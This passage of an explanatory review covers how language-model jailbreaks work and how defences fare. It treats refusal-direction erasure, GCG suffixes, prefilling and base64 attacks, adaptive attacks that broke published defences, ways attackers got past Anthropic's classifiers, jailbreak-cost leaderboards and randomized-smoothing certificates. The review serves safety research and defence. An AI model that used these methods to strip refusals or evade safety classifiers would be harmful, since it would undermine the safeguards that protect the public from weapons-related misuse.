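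Someone with the weights can make the erasure permanent, for less than $5 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The edit barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. But it did not always disable refusal. On one standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 79.9 percent of the time with Llama-2 7B when the model's default safety instructions were left out, and 22.6 percent when the conversation began with them.

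These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but there is less evidence that suffixes work by suppressing it. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The model's internal state pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the bare requests and for those with random tokens. With the working suffix, it looked much like the state for harmless requests. They caution that they tested only one model and one suffix. Ball and colleagues later found the same tendency in a far larger sample, though making GCG favour suffixes that suppress the direction improved the attack only slightly.

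Later work has kept this method but suggests that "a single direction" is a simplification. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks it in the same way, by adding and removing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off, though, in which refusing more bad requests meant refusing more good ones. Erasing one direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole families of directions can control refusal.

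*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal and showed by intervention that the two are distinct. After some jailbreaks, the model's internal state still represents the request as harmful, but the model doesn't refuse. A suffix can therefore work without disguising the request, if it breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing.

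### Attention shifts away from the request

One way to break that link is through attention. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among those tokens. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but when the suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

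For that one model, the findings form a sequence. The suffix draws attention away from the request, and the refusal direction weakens. The reply can then open with agreement, and safety training has little influence on what comes after the opening.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the shift in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran GCG for 2,000 steps with 60-token suffixes on 100 harmful requests, and computed a ratio for every attention head:

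$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the added text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

Any added text takes some attention, so the attention rate starts below 1. In Gemma 2, the median fell from about 0.8 before the search had improved the suffix to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues then took finished jailbreaks, including handwritten-style templates and long lists of example conversations, and replaced varying amounts of the added text, from none to all, with the letter "x". The more of the added text they kept, the lower the attention rate and the higher the attack's success rate. This fits the 2025 finding that suffixes that work on many requests draw unusually strong attention.

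All of that is correlation. Hu and colleagues also intervened, by sharpening the way attention is shared out. If a head gives token $i$ a raw score $s_i$, its share of the attention is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is normally 1. A lower $T$ gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share. With raw scores of 2 for a request and 1 for a suffix, treating each as one token, the request gets 73 percent of the attention at $T = 1$ and 88 percent at $T = 0.5$.

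Lowering $T$ made attacks fail more often, but Hu and colleagues give two possible reasons. Attention may return to the request, and the model refuses. Or, if the suffix has the higher score, it gets the 88 percent, and the model may attend too little to the request to answer it. Only the first explanation would confirm that lost attention to the request causes the jailbreak, and the success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

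Other internal signs of a jailbreak are similarly hard to interpret. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts leave clearly different patterns in several open models, but warns that a layer with a strong pattern doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. Skipping such layers in a version of Llama 3.1 8B blocked 78 percent of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94 percent of ordinary prompts. However, that version's refusal training had already been removed, so the experiment can't show how a prompt gets past refusal training that works.

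### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) identified two features of how companies train chat models that leave refusal easy to suppress, and designed attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to exploit each.

A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours following it, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow such an opening. When Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. Another attack forbids the usual phrases of a refusal. Reversing these rules to encourage apologies resulted in no harmful answers.

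Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, but their safety training probably contained few or no requests written that way. Both models answered some encoded requests that they would have refused in English. Attacks built on one or both of these ideas succeeded on more than 96 percent of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the companies' own safety tests.

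Wei and colleagues varied the prompts but not the training. Their comparisons therefore show that particular wordings matter, but the link to training is an inference. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still treats the second idea as a hypothesis and tests it by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why gibberish suffixes work. Random tokens are about as unfamiliar as an optimised suffix, but they had almost no effect on the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Conflicting goals better explain some suffixes, such as the partly readable one from GCG that contained an instruction.

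Wei and colleagues predicted that increasing model size alone would not solve the problem. Larger scale does not resolve conflicting goals, and it may widen the gap between what a model can process and what its safety training covers. The Kimi and DeepSeek results are consistent with this prediction.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Small changes to the input fool image classifiers, which have no refusals to suppress, and language models may be sensitive in the same way. The clearest sign is the random-token task in the *Claudini* experiments. Developers don't train models to refuse to write random tokens, so neither shallow safety training nor a refusal direction can explain why attacks work on this task. A long enough search over the input can apparently steer the output in many ways.

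The comparison with images is limited because a 20-token suffix, though short, is not a slight change in the way that a faint alteration to a picture is. The altered pictures that jailbreak image-reading chat models are a closer match. Wei and colleagues add that a jailbreak draws out something the model is able to do, while an adversarial example causes a classifier to make an error. Sensitivity helps explain why a search can find a suffix that works, but it does little to explain why refusal fails so much more easily in some models than in others.

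### Does deeper training remove the weakness?

If safety training is too shallow, the obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse later in the answer too. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer, which then breaks off into a refusal. Half the time an example was used in training, the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. The model then differed from its base version much more in the later parts of harmful answers than it had before. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

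The table shows attack success rates before and after. Where two sets of requests appear, the second is the one the attack's inventors used.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
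| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training nearly eliminated the attack it imitates, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, but suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests. One possible reason is that refusing partway through an answer depends on the same internal direction as refusing at the start, so a suffix that suppresses that direction can weaken both. The suffixes also came from the standard GCG attack, which targets only the opening of the harmful answer. An attacker who knew about the training could target a longer stretch and might succeed more often.

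More recent methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and compared them with models that had standard preference training. Staged training reduced the likelihood of tokens in unsafe answers by about three times as much in total as standard training did, and by 2.7 times as much on average between positions 20 and 100. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an unsafe answer.

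Some evidence suggests that a model could refuse further into an answer without being taught much that is new. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it in the middle of an answer, and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from this state, and became easier to tell apart as the answer went on. The state at the answer's own last token gave a much weaker signal. Even well into a harmful answer, the model has the information it would need to stop, but in normal use it keeps writing.

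## How well do defences without a proof hold up?

Developers have tried to stop jailbreaks by rejecting prompts that look like gibberish, adding protective text to the prompt, training on known attacks, and running a second model that checks for harm. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' own tests, but many then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The strongest commercial systems now combine several methods and are much harder to break, though people still break them.

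### How the main defences work

Most GCG suffixes look odd, and a perplexity filter takes advantage of that. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model:

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 (both perplexities are invented). The whole prompt then has a perplexity of about 316, and a filter with a limit of 200 rejects it. If 180 tokens of ordinary text come before the suffix instead of 20, the prompt's perplexity drops to about 35 and it passes. A filter that checks short stretches separately would still catch the suffix. But no perplexity filter catches a role-play written in fluent prose, and an attacker who knows about the filter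 can add perplexity to the loss so that the search favours suffixes that read more like normal text.

Protective prompts are text that a developer adds to make a refusal more likely, just as an attacker's suffix can make one less likely. Self Reminder surrounds the user's message with reminders to answer responsibly, and ICD (in-context defence) puts examples of refusals in front of it. PAT and RPO find their protective text with a search like GCG's, but with the opposite goal. RPO takes existing attacks, generates more with automated tools, and optimises its text until the model resists them. Nasr and colleagues trace the idea to the days of GPT-3.5, when developers added lines such as "browsing: disable" to their prompts and users learned to reply with "browsing: enable".

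A developer can also train the model itself to withstand attacks. In its thorough form, which researchers worked out for image classifiers, this puts the attacker inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is high when the model with weights $\theta$ behaves badly. For each input $x$, a search looks in $S(x)$, the set of allowed changed versions, for the $x'$ that makes the model behave worst. The developer adjusts the weights to improve the model's behaviour on $x'$, then runs the search again on the adjusted model. Each search takes a few gradient steps for images, but one GCG run on text takes 256,000 trials, so developers usually train language models on attacks collected in advance. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that repeats the search as the model changes has produced real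 robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search used.

OpenAI has tried something closer to the thorough form. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play and then trained GPT-5.6 against it. This substantially reduced the success of prompt injections, but the result doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, trains the model's internal state instead of its words. The training pushes that state away from the original model's on harmful text and keeps it the same on harmless text. A model that has started a harmful answer should then become incoherent and produce nothing useful. In principle, this doesn't depend on recognising the prompt, which makes the method attractive against unknown attacks.

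The last family leaves the chat model alone and adds a detector, a separate model that labels a prompt or a response harmful or safe. The detector gives each text a score, and above a threshold the system blocks the text and returns a standard refusal. A lower threshold stops more attacks and more innocent questions. Because the detector is a neural network too, an attacker with full access can look for a suffix that fools both models together:

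$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat model}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term is the loss GCG already uses, the second falls as the detector's score drops, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Attackers had already beaten image classifiers and their detectors this way.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Earlier white-box attacks on language models had a technical flaw that made defences look better than they were. The search works on tokens, but the attack reaches the model as text, which the software splits into tokens again. If the search picks the tokens "car" and "rot", for example, the text reads "carrot", which may be a single token, so the model receives a sequence that the search never tested. Even a slight mismatch can change the loss a great deal. Chen and colleagues modified an improved version of GCG so that the tokens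 were identical during the search and when the model generated its reply. This correction alone cut the measured robustness of most defences that use no randomness by more than 30 percent.

The table shows the share of harmful requests on which their attack failed.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ICD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
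| Self Reminder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random token masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The undefended models also scored 0 percent, so in this test the perplexity filter and the protective prompts made almost no difference. A protective prompt helps little because an attacker who has the model and knows the defence runs the same search with the protective text in place, and finds a suffix that works despite it.

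Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences guard against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks and were tested on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

Plain GCG succeeded against RPO 96 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also trained a language model to write attacks, giving it a description of the defence. In each session the model sent a prompt to the defended system, received the reply and a score, and tried again, up to five times. Reinforcement learning then adjusted its weights to favour whatever had scored well. This attacker succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because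 an attacker trained on a score can learn to get high scores without a successful attack.

Only the 96 percent figure comes from a short optimised string. The trained attacker wrote new prompts from scratch, such as one that asked for a document belonging to a character in a spy thriller. Its 100 percent success rate against Circuit Breakers is a problem for anyone relying on that defence, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work if the attacker could add only 20 tokens.

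Human attackers did better than the automated ones. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, though it tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Most individual attempts failed, so a large group with time and a reason to keep trying is a much harder test than any one participant. In one scenario with a defended version of GPT-5, about 1 in 90 submissions worked.

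### Why randomized defences seemed to survive

Three of the defences in the table alter the prompt at random before the model processes it, by replacing tokens, masking them or, in SmoothLLM's case, changing characters. Chen and colleagues' attack failed against these defences on 62 to 88 percent of requests, which the researchers attributed to a weak attack rather than strong defences.

They argue from a suffix that anyone could write, "do not answer this question". Adding it to a harmful request can make a detector label the request safe, and it takes far fewer than 20 tokens. A detector therefore shouldn't be able to withstand every suffix of 20 tokens, and an attack that mostly fails at that length has missed suffixes that would work. This is a good reason to doubt the 80 percent figure, but it doesn't give the true one, since random changes will sometimes garble the readable suffix too.

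Random changes to the prompt make GCG's search harder because it has to compare 512 candidate swaps at each step. Suppose a good swap lowers the loss by 0.1, while the random changes make each measurement of the loss vary by about 1 in either direction. The candidate with the best score then probably got it by chance. Averaging over $n$ random copies reduces the variation to $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its original size, so the attacker needs about 400 copies to bring it down to 0.05. With 512 candidates, each step then takes 204,800 runs of the model instead of 512. This makes a working suffix harder to find, but one may still exist.

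In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several randomized defences for image classifiers by averaging gradients over many random draws. Chen and colleagues note that attackers have since reduced most defences for image classifiers to 0 percent. They therefore also proved lower bounds for the randomized defences, which on average cover suffixes much shorter than 20 tokens.

### Constitutional Classifiers

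Users of a commercial chatbot don't have its weights, and the company can put detectors around it that users never see. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first published in 2025, are the best-documented example. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block.

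*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past the 2025 system and what Anthropic built in response. That system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, and the second didn't have access to the prompt. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to reply in code words or riddles, which look harmless without the prompt.

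Tricks like these can make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 percent to 32 percent and 49 percent, respectively. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

The first change was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt. It assesses the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation each time. A riddle about food flavourings, for example, can look harmless until it is read with the prompt that assigned a chemical to each flavour. This classifier needed about 50 percent more computation than the pair it replaced.

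The second change was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can be oversensitive because it never refuses anyone. In the first version, about 10 percent of traffic went on to the second stage.

The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which works on the chat model's own internal activity:

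$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the model's internal state at token $t$, taken from all its layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The probe's measurement is similar to the one along the refusal direction, except that training picks the direction that best separates harmful from harmless exchanges. The chat model already computes its internal state, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

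Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Harmful exchanges often start innocently, so a simple training method would teach the probe to give innocent openings high harm scores. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and give the most weight in training to the places where the harm scores are highest.

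In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both of their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination did better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. To beat it, an attacker has to get text past the classifier and also keep the chat model's internal state from looking harmful while the model writes its answer.

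Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. They had to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
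|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. No attacker got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In a month of background testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38 percent first reported for the 2025 system. But Anthropic's later version of that 2025 design refused 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

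The ranking in the table is also less certain than it looks, because the counts are so small. One success in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which overlaps with the range of 0.010 to 0.032 for 13 successes in 695,000. The four systems didn't all guard the same chat model either, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The reduction in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness over the earlier versions.

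No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This finding matters more than any of the rates above. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues also used automated search to get past deployed classifiers, in work published in 2026.

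### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the main models of four companies with the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, including personas, false claims of authority and text encodings. They made 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

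| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last column mixes two kinds of number. The $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The search found none for the other two models, so Timm and colleagues give a statistical lower limit. They also estimated that an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These estimates make a fairer comparison with the lower limit, and the gap is still very large.

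Biology was an exception, where no combination was universal on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested, which the technical report contradicts. It puts the cost for cyber requests alone at $24.

Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the target through repeated queries, including GCG, which generates adversarial suffixes. They left these attacks out because the searches are expensive, but they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cover only ready-made attacks.

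More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For the models it tested in mid-November 2026, the rates were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are per attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A success here may be a single answer, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so these percentages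 can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

Even a jailbreak that isn't universal can have consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreigners from using it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the reported reason was that Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company disputed the government's judgement and called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

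The government lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The 99 percent figure is for a known technique, and RPO also did well on known techniques. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after the model's return, but its definition of a jailbreak would have excluded one that worked on only a narrow set of tasks.

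### What a test without a failure proves

Suppose each attempt on a system succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a tester makes $n$ attempts without success. The chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean result, one solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

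By the rule of three, after $n$ attempts and no success, one can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about $3/n$. Timm and colleagues use the same figure of 3 to get their $14,200 limit.

Their 1,000 random combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By the rule, fewer than 0.3 percent of such combinations are universal jailbreaks for that model. Universal jailbreaks of this type are therefore rare on Fable 5. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000, so hundreds of thousands of them could still exist.

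How much reassurance the bound gives also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. If the true success rate equals the bound, $3/n$, an attacker who makes another $n$ attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 1,000 attempts with no successes therefore gives some reassurance about an attacker who will try ten times, but very little about one who will try a thousand.

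Most importantly, the rule applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade recorded 569,000 queries and no universal jailbreak, which would put the rate below about 0.005 per thousand. But the experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks. They had different skills and tools, so the bounty results couldn't be used to estimate their chances of success. Even within the programme, the queries weren't independent, because people learn from their failures and one person's attempts resemble each other.

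An attack that uses gradients is even further from a random draw. If a tester tries a million random suffixes of 20 tokens and none works, then at most about 3 in a million suffixes work. But there are $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so as many as $3 \times 10^{84}$ could still work. GCG uses gradients to search for one instead of sampling at random, so it may succeed in fewer than a million trials. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

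### The case for making attacks expensive

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if someone can eventually beat it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that every system tested could still be jailbroken, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He credits engineering effort, since more capable models were barely more resistant. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, his Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard.

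Time and money matter because a company can see what an attacker does on its commercial service. Seven hours of suspicious queries give its staff a chance to notice and close the account, and many people will give up long before that. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but still recommend using detectors as one part of a larger system because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers. Timm and colleagues similarly argue for layers of defence, since one filter may catch an attack that another misses.

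This argument is sound for casual attackers. It is weaker the better organised the attackers are, because only the first to find a universal jailbreak has to pay for finding it, and anyone who has it can then use it until the company notices. A price of $14,000 would stop most individuals but hardly any governments. Strong defences on one company's model also achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model for $58.

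The layers around a model also protect it only while it stays on the company's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any detector, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in its weights, and an attacker can search for a way past it for as long as they like.

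## What does a robustness certificate prove, and how does randomized smoothing produce one?

A certificate is a proof that a system's decision on one particular input stays the same under every change in a stated set, so a better attack can't overturn it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give a definition that amounts to this, for a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ and a radius $r$:

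$$\text{cert}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r$$

A certificate proves that no change of size $r$ or less alters a picture's label. A picture without one may be just as stable, but the method may have been too weak to prove it.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certified decision stays the same under small changes to the input, but it may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same label with a probability of 75 percent. Every picture gets a certificate, though the classifier is useless. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a real classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a radius of 0.14, 70 percent of the pictures got a certificate, but only 56 percent got both a certificate and the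 right label, so about a fifth of the certified labels were wrong. Likewise, a detector can get a certificate for labelling a harmful request as safe.

A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda by a distance of 2, and the classifier now labels it "gibbon". A certificate of radius 0.5 for the altered picture proves only that further changes of up to 0.5 won't change that label. The defender can conclude more by assuming a limit on the attacker. If the attacker can alter a picture by at most 0.5, and the picture received has a certificate of radius 0.5, then the original had the same label. For text, the certificate must cover the edits that would undo the attack. If the attacker inserts tokens, the defender needs a certificate against deleting them.

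Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, who can skip searching within the certified radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Why exact checking is out of reach

The most direct way to get a certificate would be to work out exactly what the network does to every input in the set. Many networks consist largely of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. For any fixed choice of which nodes pass their number on and which output 0, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with $n$ of these nodes can have up to $2^n$ such combinations to check.

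*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast in the worst case as the problems grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. The paper's own program avoids many of the cases in practice. It proved several properties of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU nodes and so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had by then reached networks with about 100,000 nodes, but only if developers trained the networks in a way that limited what the networks could learn.

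Another approach, which takes less computation, is to bound how fast the network's output can change. If a score $f(x)$ can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and the label flips when the score reaches 0, then the label is stable within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$. Multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives a valid $K$, but for an ordinary deep network the product is usually so large that the radius is close to zero.

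### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the label that comes up most often. In symbols, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, called the noise level. The noise follows a bell curve and changes each pixel value independently. The winning label's share of the vote is $p_A$. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from $p_A$.

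The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With $s = 0.5$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, it moves a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 194. If an attacker first moves the picture by a distance of 1, the noisy copies look almost the same as they would have without the attack. The vote can therefore change only a little, and the proof gives an upper limit on that change.

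### The worst classifier has a flat boundary

Suppose the attacker moves the picture a distance $e$ in some direction, and all the defender knows about the classifier is $p_A$. Many classifiers would produce that vote on the original picture, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them, including the one whose winning label loses the most votes after the attack.

Constructing this worst case means comparing how likely each possible noisy picture is as a copy of the original and as a copy of the altered picture. The worst classifier must give the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the original's copies. That label loses the most votes if it goes to the pictures that are least likely as copies of the altered picture, relative to how likely they are as copies of the original. With Gaussian noise, this comparison depends only on how far a noisy picture lies along the direction of the attacker's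 change, because moving it at right angles to that direction changes both likelihoods by the same factor. The worst classifier therefore gives the winning label to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. This is essentially the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse. For the flat boundary to give the winning label a share $p_A$ of the vote, it must lie at a distance $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original picture. The attack brings the picture closer to the boundary by $e$, so the share after the attack is

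$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{e}{s}\Big)$$

With a threshold of one half, the label is safe as long as this share is above 50 percent, which holds for every change smaller than

$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

For example, if $s = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certified radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. At worst, a change of size 0.5 reduces the winning label's share to 91 percent, and a change of size 1 reduces it to 63 percent.

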